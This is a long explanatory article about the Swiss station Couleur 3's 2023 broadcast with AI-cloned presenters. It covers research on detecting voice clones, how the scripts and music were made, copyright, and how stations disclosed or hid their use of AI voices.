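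One group of 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices might be artificial. When both clips were real recordings of one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one was a clone of that person's voice, the median was 83%. For two different people with similar voices, it was 11%, so the listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

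The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones.

Lavan and colleagues used fewer listeners, 50 in each of three experiments, but compared two kinds of artificial voice. They cloned the voices of 40 real speakers with ElevenLabs, using about four minutes of speech from each. They also made 40 generic AI voices that copied nobody, with matching accents and genders. Each voice read one sentence from a standard passage about rainbows. The table gives the share of each kind of voice that listeners called human.

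| Voices in the experiment | Real voices | Clones | Generic AI voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generic AI | 81% | none | 41% |
| Real and cloned | 62% | 58% | none |
| All three kinds | 72% | 70% | 39% |

Listeners could usually pick out the generic voices, but in the second experiment they could hardly tell the clones from the real people. The researchers measured this with d′ ("d-prime"), which corrects for a habit of answering "human" too often. To calculate it, they converted the share of real voices called human and the share of AI voices called human into positions on a bell curve, then subtracted the second from the first. Listeners called 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones human, which gives positions of about 0.305 and 0.202 and a d′ of about 0.10. A score of 0 means that people can't tell the difference, and this result was statistically indistinguishable from 0.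 In the third experiment, d′ for clones was 0.13, which was tiny but detectably above 0.

The three experiments used the same real recordings, but listeners called 81% of them human when they heard them alongside generic voices and only 62% when they heard them alongside clones. The researchers suggest that convincing clones made people doubt real voices too. Listeners might also doubt real presenters if their station sometimes used clones without saying when.

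The clones did better in this study than those in Barrington and colleagues' test, 39% of which passed as real. One reason may be that Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from both the human and the artificial recordings, to compare "ideal" versions of each. In Barrington and colleagues' test, the only six recordings that every listener classified correctly were real ones containing background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". Removing such sounds makes the comparison fairer in one sense, but it also removes part of what makes a voice sound human.

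Both studies differ from an hour of Couleur 3 in that the clips were mostly short and the listeners didn't know the speakers. Radio listeners hear the same presenters repeatedly, often for years, and a comedy link demands more of a voice than a test sentence about rainbows. Barrington and colleagues found that people did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 new listeners, the median score was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, though the study was too small to separate the effects of spontaneity and length.

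Repeated listening should help too. If a listener had an independent 61% chance of judging each clip correctly, a majority verdict over fifteen clips would be right about four times in five. The real gain would be smaller, because a listener who misses a clone's weakness once will probably miss it again. Other conditions make the clones harder to detect. Barrington and colleagues point out that their listeners were paying full attention to whether a voice was real, unlike someone making breakfast with the radio on.

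*Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, published in 2026, found that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but didn't make the listeners better at identifying them. The researchers hope more specialised training could teach people to use the differences their brains picked up.

These experiments make Keaten's judgement believable, though the researchers used later software. They tested whether a voice sounded human and whether it sounded like the same speaker, but not whether people who know a presenter well would accept a clone's way of talking, which was the point Multone raised.

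### Cloning in 2026

The amount of speech needed to clone a voice has fallen, though less clearly than the headline figures suggest. RTL Deutschland used four hours for its presenters, and Respeecher's figure in 2024 was two to thirty minutes. On 23 September 2026, Rechis and Cowen (2026) announced two Google speech models in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*. According to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026), the models can clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check.

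In January 2023, three months before Couleur 3's broadcast, Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system that could imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. It was a research system, and its results varied. Now anyone with access to a commercial service can get a good clone from a short sample and direct its performance.

Google's developer guide *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* describes voice and delivery as separate settings. A producer chooses a voice, types the exact words, and adds a direction such as "whispered urgently" or "warm and enthusiastic". Marks in the text add a short pause, a sigh or a laugh. In June 2023 the EBU needed an actor to give a cloned voice highs and lows. A producer can now request them in writing, which removes much of the practical advantage of voice conversion for ordinary radio links.

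A written direction is still a crude way to copy a presenter's delivery. "Cheerful" produces a cheerful reading, but each presenter is cheerful in their own way, and the producer would have to describe that or hope the sample had captured it. An actor who knows the presenter can imitate it directly.

Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* compares several companies' models, including on how human-like their variation is from one turn of speech to the next. A low score means that a voice varies less or more than a person's. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 4.58, up from 3.95 for Google's previous model, but ElevenLabs' v3 scored 5.00. Google's models came first and second in the overall ranking, which uses an index from Hume AI, whose founder, Alan Cowen, co-wrote Google's announcement. The variation score, on which Google lost to ElevenLabs, is probably more trustworthy than the overall ranking. Neither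 measures how closely a clone matches a particular person's habits.

Google also promises that quality will hold up over hours of audio, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026). That would matter for a full day of radio, since the AI voice at the Belgian station TOPradio drifted over time.

Couleur 3 could not easily repeat its experiment with Google's tool. Actu Alt Plus, a French news site, reports that Google does not offer voice cloning through AI Studio, its website for developers, in Switzerland, the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, India, Illinois or Texas. Google gave no reason, but it may be acting out of legal caution, since Illinois and Texas both have laws on biometric data, which can include voiceprints. The restriction covers only copies of real voices. Developers in France can still create a voice by describing it, and presumably those in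 Switzerland can too. A Swiss station using this tool would therefore now find it easier to invent a presenter, as in Kraków, than to clone the voice of a willing member of staff.

### Safeguards, and where they stop

Besides requiring consent, Respeecher moderates content, according to *How Respeecher enables creative uses of its voice-cloning technology while preventing misuse*, a case study the company submitted to Partnership on AI, an industry and research coalition. Respeecher also says it doesn't train public models on clients' recordings, so other customers shouldn't be able to select a Couleur 3 presenter's voice. These are the company's own claims, and a presenter would have to trust them or get them written into a contract.

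Google requires a recording of consent along with the voice sample. It deletes a stored voice after a year without use, and developers who choose not to store the voice get a key that expires after seven days. For a one-day broadcast, the seven-day key would remove much of the worry about a forgotten voice model.

Even if one voice-cloning company is careful, people can still misuse a careless company's tools. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician made the audio for $150 with ElevenLabs, whose instant cloning cost as little as $5 a month.

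Labels inside audio files offer another kind of protection. RedTech reported in 2023 that Respeecher had adopted a technical standard that adds signed information about the tool used to each file from its Voice Marketplace, a bank of ready-made voices. The article doesn't mention custom clones like Couleur 3's. Even if the files for those clones had carried this information, people listening on an ordinary radio would not have received it, because a station broadcasts the sound and not the original file. Barrington and colleagues suggest an inaudible watermark in the sound itself, which might survive the broadcast, but the listener's radio would need software to detect it.

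## Producing the scripts, the invented news and the music

The station needed thirteen hours of material for the five cloned voices, including links between songs, comedy and news flashes. In a mid-2023 interview, Multone said that ChatGPT, Claude+, Bing and Poe wrote the scripts. *Station Went AI For A Day*, a post on a radio blog, also attributed them to ChatGPT and other text generators.

The four products overlap. Poe, an app from the question-and-answer site Quora, gives access to several companies' models. One of these was Claude+, made by the American company Anthropic. Microsoft's Bing chat and ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI models. The team was probably mostly comparing two companies' models through several websites.

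### Giving a language model the station's tone

Anything particular to Couleur 3 has to go into the prompt, the text that a user types in, because a chat service has no setting for the station. The model then continues from that text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time.

According to Multone, the team described how each presenter talked, including their humour, verbal tics, and favourite subjects and references. It also fed columns the presenters had written into the software and asked for new versions. Samples usually work better than descriptions because they show details such as how long a presenter's sentences are and how soon the joke comes. A model that is only told to be "offbeat" tends to produce exclamation marks and general wackiness.

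Samples use up tokens, though, and the standard version of ChatGPT could handle about 4,000 at once in April 2023, counting both the prompt and the answer. That is roughly 3,000 words of English and fewer of French. In a long session, the earliest instructions no longer fit within this limit, and the style could revert to ChatGPT's usual polite manner.

Length was another problem, because a presenter talking over the start of a song has to finish before the singing begins. At 180 words a minute, a 20-second link is 60 words. Models of that period often missed word limits because they produced text piece by piece with no running word count. Someone then had to cut the link or generate another.

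Repeating a request gives a different text because the software picks each token partly by chance. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a link begins "It's raining in Lausanne, so", and the model gives "take" a probability of 0.6, "stay" 0.3 and "swim" 0.1. The table shows how these probabilities change at three temperatures.

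| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 78% | 60% | 47% |
| stay | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| swim | 2% | 10% | 19% |

At a low temperature, almost every draft opens the same way. Raising it produces more surprises but also more nonsense. ChatGPT's website didn't let users change the temperature, but Bing let them choose between creative, balanced and precise answers.

Repeated generation therefore works only if somebody chooses among the results. If one draft in ten were good enough to broadcast, and each attempt were independent, ten attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one usable link. Reaching 90% would take 22 attempts. The station never published its rejection rate, but Multone's description of generating over and over suggests it was high.

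The station's statement that AI had generated every text also needs qualifying for the columns. When software rewrote a presenter's column, it chose the words, but the subject, the angle and perhaps some of the jokes came from the presenter. It isn't known how many of the day's scripts began this way.

Multone said that the accuracy of the cloning shook the presenters at first, but that they later thought the voices lacked soul and some expressions sounded false, possibly because of the scripts.

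### What "training the AI" probably meant

Station managers told Keaten that it took three months to train the AI to understand the station's needs and adopt its "quirky, offbeat vibe". In machine learning, training means adjusting the numbers inside a model until its output improves. There is no sign that Couleur 3 did this to a language model. Doing so would have been difficult with the station's tools, because OpenAI did not let customers train their own versions of ChatGPT's standard model until August 2023.

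The managers were probably using the word "training" loosely. The team spent most of those three months getting to know the tools, so much of the "training" was staff learning to write prompts. Cloning the voices may have involved training in the technical sense, but Respeecher handled the cloning.

About ten people worked on the project's music, editorial content and technical side. Multone said the day cost much more than a normal one and that the station would not do it again. Respeecher's share was a few thousand euros, so most of the extra cost was probably staff time.

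He also said that the station had since destroyed the voice clones, as it had promised the presenters. This makes a cheap repeat less likely, because the station would have to pay for the voices again.

### People read it first

Multone told the Reuters Institute that people read every text before broadcast. The software therefore controlled only the wording of drafts, although the station's slogan was about AI controlling the airwaves.

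If speech filled a fifth of each hour, thirteen hours of radio would contain 156 minutes of it, or about 28,000 words at 180 words a minute. One person could read that in an afternoon, so checking the scripts would be manageable. Producing the drafts and choosing between them would have taken far longer.

Someone reading a script can easily catch an insult or an absurd claim, but is more likely to miss a small factual error, such as the wrong year for an album, because language models write false sentences as fluently as true ones. The cloned presenters had to talk about music, so such errors were a bigger everyday risk than a fake political scandal. Catching them would have required looking up the facts, and Multone didn't say whether anyone did. He also didn't say whether people listened to the finished audio as well, where a clone might stress the wrong word and spoil a line that read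 well.

A later Finnish broadcast came closer to what the slogan describes. Despite its headline, RedTech's *Canadian radio captures five times the listening time of ad-supported Spotify* describes a 20-hour programme that the Finnish public broadcaster Yle made in December 2023 with AI versions of two well-known hosts, Viki and Köpi. ChatGPT wrote the dialogue, ElevenLabs' software voiced it, and people only managed the broadcasting equipment. If that description is complete, Yle gave up the editorial check that Couleur 3 kept, which made its programme a bolder test of the technology but also riskier for a public broadcaster.

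### The news from 2070

The team's main fear was that the clones would put false news on air, so the station made the news too strange to believe. It told the AI to write items that a newsreader might read in 2070, and the cloned voices read them at the top of the hour. One item announced a temporary ban on spaceship flights over Geneva because of noise complaints. Keaten reported another in which extraterrestrial tourists had mistaken the swans on a Swiss lake for inflatable toys.

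Listeners who tune in halfway through a bulletin miss a warning given before it, but they can still recognise absurd news as invented. French-speaking public broadcasters were well aware of the danger of realistic spoof news. In December 2006 the Belgian broadcaster RTBF interrupted its evening television programmes to report that Flanders had declared independence. Many viewers believed it, and about half an hour passed before RTBF displayed a caption identifying the report as fiction.

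Setting the news in 2070 also avoided a technical problem. ChatGPT had almost no information about events after September 2021, so it could not have written a bulletin for 27 April 2023 unless someone supplied the facts. Bing could search the web, but it made mistakes when summarising what it found. Items about 2070 could not be out of date, and nobody had to check them against the day's events.

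The safeguard worked less well for some items, though. A third item announced the first underwater restaurant in Lake Zurich. Keaten called the flashes "way too futuristic to be believable", but Norway has had an underwater restaurant since 2019, and someone half-listening could easily have believed the item. They would have needed to hear the mention of Geneva spaceships or the year to realise it was invented. This is a good reason for a person to read each item rather than rely on the general instruction.

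It is less clear whether Couleur 3 also carried real news. *Station Went AI For A Day* describes "any news bulletins" as the only content that AI did not make. That can't be entirely right, because the songs in the afternoon were existing recordings. It is still plausible that human journalists read the real news, because a public broadcaster would have had good reason to insist on it. But neither Keaten nor Multone mentions human bulletins that day, and the blog post gives no source for the claim. Its author may have misunderstood an assurance that the AI would not handle real news.

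### Good texts, poor jokes

In 2023 Multone called the jokes predictable and flat, but said the routine announcements, such as the time or the next song, were very decent work. In 2024 he described the texts as "good, but not funny". At least one listener also complained about the jokes.

Keaten, on the other hand, called the jokes and laughter "contagious". As with the voices, Multone knew the originals better, but he also had a reason to be harsh. As a manager, he had promised his staff that the experiment wasn't about replacing them, and a day of brilliant AI comedy would have been awkward for him. His more detailed verdict is still the better evidence, because he credited the software where it did well.

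The way language models work partly explains the difference. They produce likely continuations, so they do time checks well, because a time check should be predictable. A punchline has to be unexpected when it arrives and make sense a moment later. Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. In the example about rain in Lausanne, it makes "swim" more likely, but it does the same for every other unlikely word, and most of those aren't funny.

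Companies had also trained their chat models to avoid giving offence, which rules out a lot of comedy. And radio humour depends heavily on shared history. A presenter can get a laugh by mentioning a colleague's disastrous interview from the day before, but a model can use that only if someone types it in.

Early tests showed the same predictability. In 2023 two researchers in Germany, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting, asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the answers were versions of the same 25 jokes. A station that wanted a new joke every few minutes for thirteen hours would soon have got repeats unless its prompts were very specific.

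AI did better in later experiments. Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz, psychologists at the University of Southern California, gave ChatGPT 3.5 and ordinary people the same short comedy tasks, such as completing a sentence or writing a humorous insult. In results published in 2024, ChatGPT's answers were funnier than those of 63% to 87% of the people, depending on the task. Its satirical headlines did about as well as those of *The Onion*, an American spoof newspaper. The 2070 news flashes resembled those headlines, so they may well have been the funniest writing in the day's broadcasts.

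Piotr Mirowski and colleagues at Google DeepMind held workshops with 20 professional comedians, many at the Edinburgh festival in August 2023. They reported that most found the models' material bland and biased, though some thought it useful for a first draft. This is compatible with the models being funnier than most members of the public, because professionals set a higher standard. Beating the public is a modest achievement on a station that employs people to be funny, and whose listeners will compare a clone's jokes with those of the presenter it copies.

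In 2025, Zhikun Wu, Thomas Weber and Florian Müller compared internet memes captioned by people, by people with AI help and by AI alone. The AI-only memes were rated funniest on average, but people working alone wrote the funniest individual ones. For a comedy station, the best jokes matter more than the average because a producer can discard the weak ones, as Couleur 3 did with its software's drafts. A good editor choosing from hundreds of drafts might therefore get better comedy than the software's average ratings suggest.

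In another 2025 study, Alessandro Zangari and colleagues altered puns to remove the double meaning, and language models often still identified the sentences as puns. The models had apparently learned what a pun usually looks like but did not reliably detect whether the double meaning was there.

All of these experiments tested short written jokes, with no familiar voice and no audience that had been listening for an hour. They also used much weaker models than those available at the end of 2026. Multone was probably right about the comedy he heard, but a new attempt would not necessarily be as flat.

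### How much of the music did computers compose?

Keaten described the day's music as never broadcast before and "composed almost entirely by computers, not people". According to his own article, however, AI produced the singing voices in the morning, composed some tracks entirely and others partly, and chose copyrighted music in the afternoon.

The afternoon's music is enough to rule out the strong version of the claim. If the change came at noon, the morning made up six of the thirteen hours, or 46% of the broadcast, so people had written most of the day's music even if every song before noon was entirely machine-made. The existing copyrighted songs had probably been broadcast before, too.

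The morning's music was also mixed. Multone said in 2023 that there were two kinds of AI music, pieces made entirely by AI and pieces in which AI accompanied a "real" singer's voice. This is hard to reconcile with the report that AI sang the morning's songs, unless the station used both kinds. It is also unclear whether "real", which is in quotation marks in the published interview, refers to an actual singer or a cloned one.

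A song with an AI singer may still have a human composer, and even a human performer. Earlier in April 2023, an anonymous producer called Ghostwriter had released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. A person wrote and performed it, and voice conversion changed the sound of the singing.

At most, the evidence shows that AI composed some of the morning's tracks and contributed to others. RTS published no playlist showing how many tracks were in each group.

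Choosing the afternoon's songs was a much smaller achievement, since ordinary scheduling software already picked songs by rules, such as leaving two hours between songs by the same artist. A language model can take a vaguer request, such as songs for a rainy Thursday, but it may suggest recordings that don't exist. The station never explained which system made the selection or how often a person overruled it.

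### From sound codes to a song

Some music generators write notes, which ordinary software instruments then play. They learn from scores which note tends to follow which, much as a language model learns about words. Other generators produce the sound itself, including the singing and the drums.

Producing sound directly is harder because a recording contains so many numbers. A three-minute track recorded at 32,000 measurements a second has 5.76 million. Many systems first compress the sound into codes. MusicGen, which Meta released in June 2023, used 50 time steps a second with four codes in each, or 36,000 codes for three minutes. Given a description such as "slow reggae with a brass section", the model predicts these codes in sequence, and a decoder turns them into sound.

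A diffusion model instead learns to remove random noise that the software has added to real music, often in compressed form. To make a new piece, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the description. Both methods are better at sounding right for ten seconds than at bringing a chorus back properly after a minute, which requires consistency over thousands of codes.

In April 2023 these systems were mostly research projects. OpenAI's Jukebox had produced songs with recognisable singing in 2020, but it needed about nine hours to make one minute of audio. Google described its MusicLM system in January 2023 but had not yet opened it to the public. Commercial tools could easily produce instrumental backing tracks. To make a complete song, the Couleur 3 team would probably have had to take lyrics from a language model, backing from one tool and vocals from another,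 then mix them by hand.

Services such as Suno and Udio now produce all of that together from a short written request. Work that must have taken much of the team's time in 2023 takes a minute or two in 2026, though someone still has to judge whether the song is good.

Listeners find AI-generated music hard to recognise. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer published a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, who heard three tracks and judged which ones AI had made. Deezer reported that 97% failed, which seems to include anyone who made a single mistake. Someone tossing a coin for each track would get all three right 12.5% of the time, so a success rate of 3% is worse than guessing. That suggests that people were confidently taking AI tracks for human ones, and it means the result depends heavily on which three tracks Deezer chose. Deezer also sells software for detecting AI music,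 so it has an interest in showing that people can't do it unaided.

In a similar case from the same year, a band called The Velvet Sundown appeared on streaming services with four named members. Bieringer (2026) recounts that people became suspicious because they could find no information about the members and no trace of concerts, and because the pictures looked AI-generated. In July 2025 the media reported that the band did not exist and that its music was made with AI. The clues she lists all came from outside the music. A radio listener, who sees no pictures and rarely looks up a band, would have had even fewer clues.

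### Who owns the songs

Switzerland's copyright act, the *Urheberrechtsgesetz*, defines the author of a work as the natural person who created it. Software and radio stations can't be authors, although a station can acquire an author's rights by contract.

SUISA, the society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Switzerland, sets out its rules in its *Declaration of AI-generated music pieces*. It treats a piece generated entirely by AI as unprotected and does not count typing a prompt as a creative contribution. Under certain conditions, people can register works made with the help of AI if they contributed something creative of their own, typically music or lyrics.

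By that standard, nobody held copyright in any Couleur 3 songs made entirely by AI. The station owed no composer for them, and it could not have used a composer's rights to stop a rival from playing the same tunes. Swiss law gives broadcasters separate rights over their broadcasts, which the station could have used against someone copying the programme itself. If a song had a human singer, the singer had rights in the performance, and anyone who wrote the melody or lyrics had rights in that part.

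A link that ChatGPT wrote from a simple prompt probably had no author in the legal sense. If a rewritten column kept enough of the presenter's original, the presenter's copyright still applied. The afternoon's songs needed the usual licences, because it makes no legal difference whether a person or a program picks a record.

Broadcasting an AI song that nobody owns can still infringe someone else's copyright. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *FAQ KI und Urheberrecht* warns that anyone who uses an infringing AI output is liable, even if they didn't know it contained protected material. Copyright doesn't cover style, so a song in the manner of a famous singer is allowed, but one too similar to a particular song may not be. The Chancellery recommends checking AI results before use, for example with a web search, though that works better for sentences, where it is fairly reliable, than for melodies,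 where it works badly. Couleur 3's rule that people read everything first would not have revealed a borrowed tune, though staff at a music station might well have recognised one.

Broadcasters also need to keep track of which songs are AI-made. German courts presume that music played in public belongs to the repertoire of GEMA, SUISA's German counterpart, unless the user shows otherwise, so a German station that plays a copyright-free AI track may have to prove that it owes nothing. In *Die GEMA-Vermutung im Zeitalter der KI-Musik*, Bieringer asks whether the presumption still makes sense, given that AI tools can't hold copyright and their music is increasingly hard to tell from other music.

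The hardest dispute is over the music that companies use to train their generators. On 11 March 2024, almost eleven months after the broadcast, SUISA announced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI platforms could use its members' works only with a licence, and called for fair payment. SUISA represents one side of the dispute, and its declaration could not settle how Swiss law applies to models trained abroad. Record companies have since begun to make deals. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner with Suno that November.

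Those agreements don't cover every composer or every generator. SRG SSR considers the copyright questions unresolved and now refrains from creating AI songs for its normal music rotation, though Couleur 3 could still make some for a programme about AI.

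## Telling listeners that the voices were not human

Someone switching on Couleur 3 at 7 a.m. could judge only by the sound whether a voice was human. Lavan and colleagues found that people tend to mistake voice clones for human voices, so much of a station's audience probably won't notice clones if the station doesn't disclose them. Accounts differ on when Couleur 3 told its listeners.

### Every 20 minutes, or at noon?

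Keaten wrote at the time that listeners got a reminder every 20 minutes. Radio Ink gave the same interval and added that the message asked for feedback through WhatsApp. In 2024, however, Multone told the Reuters Institute that the station "didn't say a lot" at first, waited to see how the audience reacted, and announced the experiment at noon.

No known original RTS statement or recording of the morning broadcast settles the matter. The number of reports doesn't help much, because Radio Ink and others relied on what RTS told the press. Keaten is a better source, since he interviewed Multone and described the reminder in detail, including the music behind it, but he didn't say what time of day it first aired.

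The listeners' messages are better evidence. According to an RTS statement that Keaten cited, hundreds arrived in the morning, shortly after the programme began. One critic called the project a waste of time for a publicly funded station, so that person knew about it. Another message, which *Station Went AI For A Day* dates to the first several hours, said that the experiment "definitely doesn't replace humans". Some people may have written in only because the presenters sounded odd, or after reading about the experiment elsewhere. Still, hundreds of messages in a morning are easier to explain if the station was asking for them.

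A manager has no obvious reason to invent six hours of silence, which counts in favour of Multone's version. But he was speaking fifteen months later, in an interview the institute edited for clarity and length, and "we waited a bit" is an odd way to describe six hours. When the interviewer asked whether the station had needed a lot of disclaimers, he answered "Of course".

Both accounts could be partly right. The station may have run its teasing reminders all morning and given a plain explanation at noon, which Multone remembered as the announcement. The reminders may instead have started only at noon, but that fits the morning's messages less well. The 2023 account is better supported, though nothing shows that the first reminder went out at 6 a.m.

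### A notice that sounded like a film trailer

Keaten quoted the reminder in English, though the station broadcasts in French. A soothing, raspy female voice spoke over an eerie track that reminded him of a science-fiction film. "AI is taking your favorite radio by storm," it announced. It said that the presenters' "digital alter egos" had taken over for 13 hours, "without mercy or respite", and were there to unsettle and surprise. It added that a robot had written the reminder too. According to *Station Went AI For A Day*, cloned voices also read the reminders.

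In its case study for Partnership on AI, Respeecher named disclosure in creative work as its greatest obstacle, because telling the audience that a voice is synthetic can spoil the immersion. Couleur 3 solved this problem by making its reminder a joke, so that it became part of the entertainment. People are also more likely to listen to a funny reminder than a dull one. The reminder still included the essential facts that the voices were clones and that AI was behind the programme.

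The voice weakened the disclosure by telling listeners it was "up to you to unravel what's real and what's fake", when a disclosure should tell them which is which. The line also implied that some of the presenters were real, although the station said that every voice was a clone. On a comedy station, listeners could easily mistake a robot takeover announced over spooky music for a sketch. A plain sentence in an ordinary tone, saying that the presenters were computer copies and that software had written their words, would have removed the doubt.

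### How many listeners a reminder reaches

Over thirteen hours, Couleur 3 reminded listeners three times an hour that the voices were not human, for a total of 39 reminders. Many people listen to the radio for only a few minutes at a time, so some could have missed them all.

If the reminders come exactly 20 minutes apart and someone tunes in at a random moment, the wait for the next reminder is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 minutes, and averages 10 minutes. A person who listens for t minutes, where t is less than 20, hears no reminder if the wait is longer than t. The probability of this is 1 − t/20, so someone who listens for ten minutes has a 50% chance of missing every reminder. The table applies the same calculation to other intervals.

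| Time spent listening | Miss every reminder, 10 minutes apart | 20 minutes apart | 60 minutes apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| 10 minutes | 0% | 50% | 83% |
| 15 minutes | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| 30 minutes | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Real schedules are less regular because a reminder has to wait for a song to end. If the gaps alternated between 10 and 30 minutes, the average would still be 20, but 37.5% of people who listened for 15 minutes would hear no reminder, compared with 25% if the gaps were all 20 minutes. This is because people who tune in at random are more likely to land in a long gap than a short one.

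The average listener tuned in for 54 minutes, long enough to hear two or three reminders in one sitting. Someone who split that time into six nine-minute visits would have about a 3% chance of missing every reminder, but a 55% chance of still not knowing after the first visit. These figures generously assume that people take in every reminder broadcast while their radio is on.

If Multone's account is right, many more listeners would have missed the disclosure. Nearly half the broadcast came before noon, and anyone who tuned in only then would never have learned about the experiment from the radio, however long they listened. If a third of the station's usual weekday audience listened only in the morning, that would be about 47,500 people. The true share is unknown, but radio audiences are usually largest at breakfast.

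### When and where to say it

A station could put a spoken notice before every link. This is the only method that reaches nearly everyone before they hear the clone, and the notice is more likely to be included if somebody shares a clip. The notices would be tiresome and would badly weaken the comedy, but they needn't take more airtime than longer, less frequent reminders. If Couleur 3 had a link every four minutes, a three-second notice before each of the 195 links would take just under ten minutes, while 39 reminders of 30 seconds each would take about twenty.

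Periodic on-air notices don't interrupt the jokes and leave time for an explanation, but many people who tune in briefly won't hear them. A notice on the station's website can give far more detail, such as whose voices the station cloned and who checked the scripts, and it stays available after the broadcast, but hardly any listeners will see it while driving.

One advantage of waiting until afterwards is that the station learns what people think of the sound before they know where it came from. In *Study*, a report for Radio Ink, Coats (2026) described a blind test with 1,326 weekly radio listeners, who rated AI and human voiceovers almost equally but reacted differently to them once they learned the source. If Couleur 3 had really kept quiet until noon, it could have compared the morning's reactions with the afternoon's, though only roughly, since different people listen at different times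 of day.

A station that tells listeners only afterwards that the voices were not human deceives them in the meantime. Drew Carey's listeners were deceived in this way when he first tried out his AI double. A station that wants a blind test can pay a few hundred volunteers to listen to clips and tell them the truth at the end, instead of testing its whole audience.

### What labels do to trust

Broadcasters might worry that frequent notices will put people off, and some research supports this. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

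Two other experiments, reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, measured trust in the content itself. People saw social media posts with AI-generated images, and labels reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A drop of 0.21 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 42nd percentile. The labels had a smaller effect on people's willingness to share the posts, reducing it by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations.

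*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this shift, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

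These results are compatible, because an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, but people learn from a label on a realistic picture that the event may never have happened. A cloned presenter is probably more like the picture, since listeners learn from the label that someone they know did not say those words. *From AI labels to trust* reports a third experiment, in which labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but did not directly change trust.

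The wording also matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The researchers thought that people took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. Couleur 3's quoted reminder could be misunderstood in the same way, because it mentioned only the robot and not the staff who had read every script before broadcast.

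Adding such details doesn't reliably restore trust. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a news experiment in which disclosures covering human oversight and accountability led more people to check the sources but lowered trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred the detailed version. It also cites a study by Li and Lu, in which readers responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it was protecting someone's privacy than when it said it was saving money. They still trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs. Listeners may likewise forgive AI voices more easily when they are meant to start a debate than when they are meant to save on wages.

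The evidence is thin for journalism in general and thinner for radio. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review, found only ten studies on disclosure, several of which tested it together with other changes. Of the experiments above, only the blind test that Coats described used radio voices. A fall in trust isn't always bad. If people trusted a link because they thought their favourite presenter had said it, they should trust it less when they find out otherwise.

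Concealing the use of AI may be worse than disclosing it. Schilke and Reimann also found that people were trusted less when someone else exposed their use of AI than when they admitted it themselves. Talkers' *Edison* (2026) reports a survey in which 66% of weekly podcast consumers reacted negatively to the idea of a favourite host using an AI version to present the show. A third said they would feel deceived, and 28% betrayed. The survey asked about a hypothetical and apparently lasting change, so the answers may overstate the reaction to a single day, but they suggest why a station might be tempted to say nothing.

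### Thy, the host nobody had met

CADA, a hip-hop station in Sydney, did not tell listeners that the host of its show *Workdays with Thy* was a voice clone. The show aired on weekdays from 11 a.m. to 3 p.m. According to a reader's summary on radioinfo, an Australian trade site, the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported that the show began in November 2024 and had an audience of 72,000. The public found out about the clone in April 2025.

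In *Meet Thy*, published in The Carpet, the journalist Stephanie Coombes had followed up a tip. Thy had no surname, biography or social media accounts. Her photograph appeared only on websites belonging to CADA and its owner, ARN, and several people Coombes spoke to at the company had never heard of Thy. Coombes then listened to past shows and heard a rather mechanical voice announcing songs shortly before the hour. The voice said "old school" on two different days, and it sounded exactly the same both times.

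The matching words were weak evidence by themselves, because a station can reuse a clip of a real presenter. As with The Velvet Sundown, most of the clues came from outside the audio. Thy also spoke so little that listeners had few chances to notice anything.

The voice was based on a real person's. ARN said it had been testing AI audio tools with the voice of Thy, "an ARN team member". Radioinfo reported that she worked in finance and that Thy was her real name, whereas Coombes's source had said that the employee in the photograph went by a different name. Lee (2025) reported in *ARN’s AI voice creator speaks out on 'presenter' Thy* that ElevenLabs, which supplied the technology, said she had consented. Her consent settled matters between her and ARN, but it did not inform listeners that the voice was not human.

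ARN's statement said the trial had reinforced "the unique value that personalities bring" to content, which is close to what Multone concluded. But Couleur 3 had invited its audience to judge the experiment, while ARN explained its trial only after journalists had exposed it. The statement, as radioinfo quoted it, did not say why ARN hadn't told listeners. Dozens of people had recently lost their jobs at ARN, and staff worried that clones would replace more of them. Coombes noted that Thy seemed to be the only visibly non-white host across nine ARN stations, and estimated that a human could have done the job for about 35,000 Australian dollars.

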